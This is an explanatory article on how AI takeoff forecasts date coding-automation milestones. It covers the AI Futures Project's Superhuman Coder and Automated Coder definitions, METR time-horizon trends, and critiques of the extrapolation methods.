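# Automated coding milestones in AI takeoff forecasts

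## What timelines and takeoff models calculate, and why coding comes first

Forecasts of advanced AI usually include two estimates. A timeline is an estimate of when a given AI capability will arrive. Takeoff is the period from the full automation of coding (or of AI research as a whole) to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the speed of takeoff is how long that period lasts. Either the timeline or the takeoff can be short while the other is long. For example, a forecaster may think that automated coding is ten years away but that superintelligence will follow within months.

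The forecasts that rely most on coding come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants. It published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, supported by separate timelines and takeoff forecasts. In December 2025 it replaced both forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Much of its data comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists the automation of AI research among its subjects. *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI's overview of its work, describes how the organisation studies what drives AI progress and keeps databases on chips, training runs and investment. Forethought, another research organisation, has built its own takeoff models.

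### The feedback loop

All of these models are built around a feedback loop. AI does part of AI research, and that research raises software efficiency, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing. Better software makes better AI, which then does more of the research.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing and debugging code and assembling data), running them, and analysing the results. AI can help at every stage. Automated researchers would also have advantages over any human team, because a company with enough chips could run many copies at once, day and night.

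Progress need not accelerate, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones go, and better software does not by itself produce more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* examined two further obstacles. A fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. Forethought expected both to slow progress without necessarily stopping it from accelerating, since better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. But when the AI Futures Project added the training delay to its model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecasts.

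A takeoff model mostly computes whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find.

### The quantities in the models

The main measure of AI capability in these models is **effective compute**, which is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train an AI) multiplied by software efficiency. If a company trains its new model with 3 times the compute of the last one, and its software efficiency has risen 4-fold in the meantime, effective compute has gone up 12-fold. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods and 12 times the last model's compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the same idea under the name "effective FLOP".

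Effective compute is a rougher measure than the multiplication suggests. To say that new software reaches the same capability with a quarter of the compute, one needs a benchmark to establish that two AIs are equally capable. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and add that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Their website now shows Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, by default. In the model, the index and effective compute are interchangeable, because every tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index.

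An AI's **time horizon** is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% version. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human times. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter figure. It measures task difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unattended. The AI usually finishes several times faster than the human would. Its success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks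 that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

The error bars are wide. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

**Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. At an uplift of 2, an engineer does in one day what used to take two. Counting lines of code does not give this number directly. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) pointed out that this isn't 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. (Kwa still put the gain in researchers' total output above 2-fold, if the new code is as good as the old.)

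**Overall speed-up** is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, and it is usually much smaller than the speed-up in researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra of METR estimates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). For AI to double the pace of progress while the supply of chips grows at its old rate, software efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, because it is only one of the two factors in effective compute. Labour is only one input to software efficiency, so it has to speed up even more. Cotra estimates a factor of roughly 4 to 9, allowing for uncertainty about the starting figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5, and about 8 as its interpretation of the AI Futures Project's model. These figures cover all of a researcher's work,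 so a company whose engineers speed up only their coding, by a factor of five, may have sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two.

The other input is **experiment compute**, the computing power a company spends on research experiments as opposed to training or serving its models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how the two inputs depend on each other: researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips are wasted if nobody has an idea worth testing. This limits how much automated coding can speed up research, because once writing code takes almost no effort, the rate of progress depends on how long researchers wait for chips.

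**Research taste** is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. If a company can run only a limited number of experiments, better taste produces more progress from each one. That is why taste replaces coding as the main driver of progress in the later part of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), where further improvements in coding have less and less effect.

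### Why coding comes before the rest of research

The AI Futures Model splits the human contribution to AI software research into coding and research taste, with coding automated first. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also do the rest of the research.

One reason for the split is that coding is easier to measure than research taste. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks provide much more evidence about software engineering than about generating or ranking research ideas. A modeller with several years of data on coding and almost none on taste will naturally start with coding, but the lack of data on taste is no reason to expect AI to master coding first.

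How companies train AI provides better reasons to expect coding to come first. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can test code in seconds, while a bad choice of research direction may take months to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. It also describes a test from METR's latest evaluation, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

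Automatically graded benchmarks also tend to overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Models can be trained on any task that a computer can grade, so, as METR acknowledges, it is hard to build a gradable test that avoids this problem. In follow-up studies, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The lead in coding may therefore be larger on benchmarks than in the coding work that a company needs done.

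AI companies have also aimed to automate software engineering, with products such as OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code. Coding is a large part of running experiments, because someone has to write the test, debug it, prepare the data and get it all working across many machines. Automating that work makes every experiment quicker to set up, whoever had the idea.

The order is still an assumption, and some evidence counts against it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with expert humans in research taste. Those tasks had checkable answers, which is where AI training works best,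 so the results may be weak evidence of how well AI would choose a research programme for the next year. But if AI research taste is already that good, the time between automated coding and automated research could be short. Halstead also took the result as a sign that automated coding is nearer.

The AI Futures Model can account for some of this. It uses the same formulas throughout, with milestones marking the points where new dynamics appear, and the research taste of an AI that has just reached the coding milestone is an adjustable input. Other forecasters don't use a coding milestone.

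### How to read a forecast

These models produce a range of dates with probabilities attached. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which it has a 10% and a 90% chance. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the median for automated coding in mid-2032, the 10th percentile in mid-2027 and the 90th in 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median and the 90th is more than fifty years after it, so the median alone leaves out most of the forecast.

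The spread comes from Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller gives each uncertain input a range, and a computer repeatedly draws a value for every input and runs the model forward. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden use an input called *r* for the returns to software research. After full automation, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They let *r* fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with equal ratios equally likely, so the median is 1.2, which is three times 0.4 and a third of 3.6. About 58% of draws land above 1, which is where the paper's "~60%" chance of acceleration comes from. With the other inputs included, the simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten will.

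A percentage of this kind is only as reliable as the input ranges used to calculate it. The AI Futures Project says that some of its inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the guesses is how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon will be. According to METR, changing that input alone can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

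The spread of a model's results doesn't account for mistakes in the model itself. Forecasters therefore adjust the output by hand and publish the result as their "all-things-considered" view. Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. But he predicted a faster takeoff than the model did, with a 60% chance instead of 43% of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

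It isn't clear that such adjustments help. Lifland had also chosen a later date than the AI 2027 model's, 2030 instead of December 2028, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked better. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress there 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and if they are right, choosing the later date was a mistake.

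Published medians also change for reasons that have little to do with AI. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, and its makers attributed more of the change in their views to better modelling than to new evidence. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

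Since August 2026 the forecasts have also assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Before that, the group's supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none, so older medians are not strictly comparable with newer ones. The November forecasts keep the condition, worded as "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Estimating when these systems will actually appear therefore also requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

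## How the coding milestone is defined

The AI Futures Project has also changed which event its headline date refers to. In April 2025 it forecast when a **Superhuman Coder** (SC) would arrive, and in December 2025 it switched to an **Automated Coder** (AC). Both are AIs that can do a company's coding without human coders, but an AC can be much slower and more expensive to run.

### The Superhuman Coder

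*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the superhuman coder (SC) as an AI system that would let a company, using 5% of its computing power, run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers could run 6,000 agents, each doing in one day what would take its best engineer 30 days.

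An AI that can do only an average engineer's work does not meet the milestone, however cheap it is, because the comparison is with the best engineer. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) also requires the AI to do as well when compared with top coders in other specialities, so an AI that was brilliant at making chips run faster but poor at preparing data would not qualify.

Speed here means the time taken to finish a task. An AI that writes code a thousand times as fast as a person, and then spends hours correcting its own mistakes, may not be 30 times as fast. The requirement for copies is really about price, because thousands of agents have to fit into 5% of the company's compute. (The two forecasts differ slightly on this point. *Timelines Forecast* counts copies per research engineer and *Takeoff Forecast* counts them per researcher, which sets a higher bar at a company with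 more researchers than engineers.)

The milestone covers the coding tasks in AI research, such as implementing an experiment, but not deciding which experiments to run. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's main scenario, human scientists still direct large teams of AI coders. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first SC to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they didn't include this in the definition. If coding were the last research skill that AI mastered, the first SC could do the rest of the research too.

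One of the AI 2027 timelines models treats cost and speed as a separate step, which shows how much the 30-fold requirements matter. Before that step, the AI can already do the company's real coding projects at human cost and speed. It can handle codebases of more than 500,000 lines, work from a vague description without ready-made tests, and keep several connected projects going. Lifland estimated that making such an AI 30 times as fast and numerous would take another 6.9 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% interval from one month to four years. Jurkovic estimated 6 months, and two professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated 13.5. The median estimates are a fairly small part of the total time to the milestone, but the upper end of Lifland's interval is long enough to change a forecast substantially.

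### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder (AC) by imagining that a leading present-day AI company removes all its human coders and lets an AI use up to 5% of its compute. The AI is an AC if the company's work then goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

This definition has no 30-fold requirements, and the AI has to match the company's actual staff rather than a staff in which everyone is like its best engineer. Like the SC, an AC doesn't need research taste.

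Human coders can still be useful once there is an AC. Suppose a company's coders produce 100 units of work a week without AI, the AI alone also produces 100, and together they produce 250. The AI is an AC, but laying off the coders would cut output by 60%. The AI Futures Project describes the AC as full automation of coding, which is stronger than the test justifies.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* distinguishes parity from full automation. Parity, a term from Ajeya Cotra, is the point at which a company would be better off firing all the humans in a field than going back to the AI of 2020. Full automation comes later, when firing them would slow the work by only about 5%. For AI research and development as a whole, the essay gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation. The AC is roughly parity for coding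 alone.

A good reason to choose the weaker test is that a strict definition can make the date depend on the last person in the job. *Full automation is a slippery metric* gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that isn't fully automated because one human monitor remains. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) allows for that last person by setting its target at 99%.

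In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave an informal version of the test, under which a company has reached the AC milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This version is easier to picture, but it drops the compute limit and brings in everything else a company cares about. A company might choose the AI to save on salaries, even if it was a little slower than the engineers. Another might keep its engineers because it didn't dare run code that no person had read.

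Neither version specifies who counts as a coder. Researchers at AI companies also write code, and engineers do plenty of work besides coding. If only people with "engineer" in their job title leave, the remaining researchers can catch some of the AI's mistakes, which makes the test easier to pass.

### Comparing forecasts from 2025 and 2026

An AC needs less efficiency than an SC, so any one model should predict an earlier date for the AC. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the AC. A single run with every input at its median reached the SC in December 2031. These are different kinds of estimate, so the difference of about a year is only a rough guide to how much the change of milestone matters.

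Comparing the superhuman coder (SC) date from one model with the automated coder (AC) date from another can understate how much the forecast changed. One version of the AI 2027 model put SC in December 2028. The new model's AC date is two years later than that, but its SC date is three years later. The AI Futures Project's figure of "three to five years" for the change between its models compares SC with SC.

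Takeoff lengths are even harder to compare. A takeoff measured from the AC is longer than one measured from the SC, even if every event happens on the same date in both forecasts. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, has also become easier to reach, because the AI no longer has to be 30 times as fast or as numerous. The 2025 estimate of the time between automated coding and automated research therefore covers a period with different start and end points from those of a 2026 estimate.

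In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues shifted their main focus again, from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their informal test has the same form as the one for the AC but sets a higher standard for the humans. It is met when a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

### The later milestones

The AI Futures Model has four milestones after the AC, and three of them also appeared in AI 2027 in a different form.

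| Milestone | AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Resources allowed | AI 2027, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Research taste as good as if all the company's researchers were as skilled as its best one; must also be an AC | 1% of the company's compute, plus the AC's 5% for coding | Does the best researcher's job 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median; must also be an AC | Same as for SAR | Twice the gap on a logarithmic scale, with 30 times the speed and copies |
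| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare; half of US AI compute to do any 10% of the jobs at once | No equivalent |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Can do 95% of remote jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median professional | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | Twice the gap at every cognitive task |

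The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) gets a smaller compute budget for research taste than the automated coder (AC) gets for coding because companies now use less human labour to choose experiments than to write code.

TED-AI is meant to be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but Redwood Research objects that the test in the table may be too easy. Redwood adds a requirement that an employer would prefer the AI to the top human expert in any important field of research, apart from physical work. Without this requirement, an AI could qualify by automating 95% of remote jobs even if the best scientists were still better at their own work. The AI Futures Project warns that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, which makes the dates for TED-AI and ASI less reliable than those for the AC and SAR.

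**"Twice the gap"** needs a scale on which to measure skill. For the SIAR, the AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited supply of researchers like those at the company, as if it could recruit from many parallel Earths. It works out what percentile the AI would reach among them, and converts the percentile into standard deviations from the median as if skill followed a bell curve. If *s* is the number of standard deviations, an AI is a SIAR when

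*s*(SIAR) − *s*(best researcher) = 2 × [*s*(best researcher) − *s*(median researcher)].

The median researcher scores zero, so a SIAR needs three times the best researcher's score. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, which is about one in 740, a SIAR would be at 9, which is about one in nine billion billion. The score measures how rare such a person would be, but it is a poor measure of how much better their research would be. To estimate that, the model also needs the ratio between the value of a top researcher's experiments and a median researcher's.

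The AI 2027 version measured the value of the work directly, on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the AI's lead over the best researcher has to be twice the best researcher's lead over the median researcher. If the best researcher's work is worth 4 times the median researcher's, the AI's has to be worth 16 times the best researcher's. Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe this requirement as two more doublings than the human gap, but the two descriptions agree only when that gap is 4-fold. If it is 8-fold, doubling the gap on the logarithmic scale gives 64-fold, while adding two doublings gives 32-fold.

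For ASI, the result also depends on which humans are in the comparison. The best of a million accountants will probably be further from the median than the best of a hundred glaciologists, because there are more accountants. The AI Futures Project therefore uses everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, as the population for every profession, and assumes they had all trained for the job.

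### Shares of code and shares of research

AI companies publish figures that look like progress towards the AC but measure something else. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, the company's AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported this instead as 90% of Claude's own code.

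Estimates of the share of Anthropic's code written by AI vary with what people count. In late 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at about 90% for most teams, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, put it at "pretty much 100%" across the company, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then published a report in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* took from it the 80% figure for production code, while The Decoder cited a figure of over 90%, which includes scripts.

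Even a consistently measured share of AI-written code would not show that a company could do without its engineers. Google's figure rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, according to TechSpot. If Google's engineers still wrote as much code as before, AI would have gone from writing a third as much as they did to writing three times as much, without replacing any of their code. Companies also produce more code when it gets cheaper, and some of the extra code is worth too little to pay an engineer to write, such as a script that someone runs once and deletes.

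Someone also has to decide what the code should do. The Redwood Research essay describes an attempt to have AI build two very large pieces of software almost on its own, each of which might take people between 3 and 30 years. The AI got through what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. It wrote nearly all of the code, but a person first spent an hour or two writing instructions, and then had to remind it of its priorities, tell it to keep going and get it to clean up its code, which was still of low quality. These projects were also unusually favourable to AI, because it could easily test its own work. On less clearly specified projects, according to the essay, poor judgement about software is often the main obstacle.

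The software developer Armin Ronacher argues that human review becomes the bottleneck once AI has made writing code fast. Pi, an open-source project, automatically closes proposed changes from people who aren't already trusted. Ronacher proposes that AI review code before a person sees it, which would reduce the human work but not eliminate it. If every change needs an engineer's approval, a company can have AI write 100% of its code and still be unable to continue development when its engineers leave.

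Amodei drew a similar conclusion from the 90% figure. He said that a company in this position usually needs just as many software engineers, who spend their time on harder problems and on supervising the AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into production, but the company did not yet think AI had doubled the speed of its research.

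Another Anthropic figure covers AI research and development as a whole, which includes much more than code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "led" about 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it.

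IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI R&D work. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. At the "leads" level, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, though AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of it.

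The 26% figure is better evidence about research than a count of code, but it can't be read as 26% of the way to an AC. It combines coding with all the other research work, so Claude could lead most of the coding and very little of the rest. It also describes work in a company full of engineers, whereas the AC test is about what would happen without them. Claude did the rating, so any tendency to overrate its own part would raise the figure.

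### Testing the definition

"Present day" could mean December 2025, when the AI Futures Project published the definition, or the date of each new forecast. The target stays fixed under the first reading, but under the second it can become harder or easier to reach. A company that doubles its engineering staff becomes harder to automate. But if its computing power has grown tenfold, 5% of the new supply equals half of its entire old supply, so an AI that would have needed far too much computing power in 2025 may now qualify.

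Under the 5% limit, an AI that needed 20% of a company's compute to replace its coders would not be an AC, though the company might still use it for its most valuable projects. AI research could therefore speed up before anyone reached the milestone. The same AI could also be an AC at one company and not at another, since a company with twice the chips and the same number of engineers can use twice as much compute to replace each of them.

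The milestone would be hard to observe directly. No company is likely to remove all its coders as a test, and one that did would still need to know how fast the same people would work without AI. Layoffs wouldn't reliably show whether a company had reached the milestone, because companies cut staff for many reasons, and a company with an AC might keep its engineers because they still made the AI more productive.

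Chan and colleagues propose that companies track several indirect measures, including how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time, and how spending is split between people and computing. They also suggest controlled comparisons of people and AI, which would come closer to the AC test. They don't expect any single measure to be enough.

Companies also keep much of the evidence secret from outsiders. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Even the people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

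Forecasters therefore work from quantities they can measure. They estimate the time horizon an AC would have or, in the AI Futures Project's later work, its coding uplift.

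## Dating the milestone from the length of tasks AI can do

AI time horizons have doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, and faster in recent years. One way to date the Automated Coder (AC) is to extend that trend. A forecaster collects the horizons of successive AI models, fits a curve relating them to effective compute, and decides what horizon an AI would need to count as an AC. The curve gives the effective compute at which an AI should reach that horizon, and a projection of effective compute gives the date.

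The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes. In April 2026 the project still considered the measure the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws.

### A worked example

Suppose the best AI today has a horizon of 2 hours, and an AC needs one of 2,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work. That is a 1,000-fold increase, or about 10 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, the AC arrives in about 40 months.

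Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.24, and all ten together take about 26. In general, if the first doubling takes *T* months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take

*T* × [1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ] / *a* months.

The total time for *n* doublings never exceeds *T*/*a*, however large *n* gets. In this example, that limit is 4/0.1 = 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 40. By coincidence, the steady trend reaches 2,000 hours in the same month.

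| Assumptions | Doubling time stays the same | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours now, 2,000 needed, first doubling takes 4 months | 40 months | 26 months |
| 6,000 hours needed | 46 months | 28 months |
| First doubling takes 5 months | 50 months | 33 months |
| 1 hour now | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 second now | 91 months | 36 months |

Tripling the requirement to 6,000 hours adds about 6 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 2 months if each doubling is faster than the last. A forecaster who assumes that doublings will keep getting shorter therefore has to be right about that assumption, but can be less exact about the horizon an AC would have.

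The AI Futures Model applies its curve to effective compute instead of calendar time. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that effective compute grows tenfold a year. It would then multiply by about 2,150 in 40 months and by about 150 in 26 months. Under the two curves, an AC would need those multiples of the effective compute of today's best AI. If a chip shortage slows growth to about threefold a year, the requirements stay the same and both waits double. If AI speeds up research, effective compute grows faster and the waits get shorter. The curve also reaches an infinite horizon at a particular level of effective compute, not on a fixed date. The AI 2027 model drew its curve against time and then shortened the result to allow for AI's help with research, which introduced errors of its own.

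### METR's measurements

METR's human times are mostly averages of skilled contractors' successful attempts, calculated with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. Each AI gets six tries at every task. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

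Going from 27 hours to 2,000 hours takes a little over 6 more doublings, which at 3.6 months each gives a date of September 2028. But the AI Futures Project sets its requirement in 80% horizons, which are much shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the ratio is similar for the newest models, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%, and the steady trend reaches 2,000 hours around the middle of 2029.

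The 27-hour figure is less certain than the doubling time. METR's previous set of tasks gave unreliable horizons above 16 hours because it had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. As models' horizons approached 16 hours, the estimates depended more on METR's method of analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

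The human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in those times. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast by 4 or 5 months. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones raised the horizons by 28–47%. In all these variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

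No one has tested whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled contractors. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

The choice of tasks has mattered more. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over ten doublings, the difference is more than 11 months. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days.

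A given increase in task length also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Above and below that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AI ability improved at a constant rate, the horizon would grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes, and a forecaster could mistake this for a lasting acceleration. This effect can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models already had horizons longer than 30 minutes by then.

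*METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. Once it uses a sizable share, it can't keep growing so much faster than the total. METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of 2026 horizons would exceed 100 hours on software tasks like those METR was using at the time, and that METR might be unable to make enough such tasks to measure this. METR's 27-hour result is well below 100 hours, but it comes from a different and harder set of tasks, so it isn't a clear test of the guess.

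These figures apply only to the kind of work that METR tests. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Newsroom America reported that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the November update's tests of judgement.

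### Does each doubling get easier?

One argument for a faster-than-exponential curve assumes that AI will eventually do better than skilled people at software tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, in the sense that no task would be too long for it. Steady doubling never produces an infinite number, so the trend would have to bend upwards at some point.

The weakness of this argument is that METR defines a horizon using a fixed success rate, such as 50%, rather than by comparing AI's success rate with people's. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still fail most tasks that take ten years, which would make its horizon finite. The AI 2027 forecasters acknowledged this, but replied that horizons might still become extremely long. Even if the curve must eventually bend upwards, it might not do so until after the AC arrives.

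A second argument is that someone who can run a one-month software project can probably run a two-month one, whereas a two-day task may need planning skills that a one-day task doesn't. The AI 2027 forecast suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step is between five and six doublings of task length. If each doubling is 10% easier than the one before, the difficulty after six doublings is 0.9⁶ = 0.53 of its starting level, so the model's 10% roughly matches this guess.

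Later doublings in task length might be harder for AI even if they would be easier for people. Today's models learn from examples, and there are far more worked examples of short programming tasks than of year-long projects. Long projects also take longer to practise on.

The trend has accelerated. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months in the most recent stretch, which had few data points. Companies had begun training their models to act as agents, and METR noted that this might have been a one-time boost. An exponential fitted the models released up to then much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR's 2026 estimates of the doubling time, 131 days in January and about 110 in November, suggest that doublings are getting shorter, but METR changed its tasks both times. A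 single switch to a faster exponential could also produce these numbers, and it would never lead to an infinite horizon.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 curve

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model, based on its text and code. The simpler of the model's two methods used time horizons, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and about the same chance that growth would be exponential, with a constant doubling time. They then chose the horizon an AI would need to reach to count as a Superhuman Coder (SC). Nikola Jurkovic's central choice was six weeks, and Eli Lifland's was ten years.

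titotal's most striking objection concerned the date on which the curve becomes infinite. It is *T*/*a*, or 4.5/0.1 = 45 months after the start, and neither today's horizon nor the SC's appears in that formula. One could start from a horizon of a nanosecond, require a trillion years, and still get an SC before the end of 2029. A reader tried something similar with the full simulation, replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because many of the runs used other curves.

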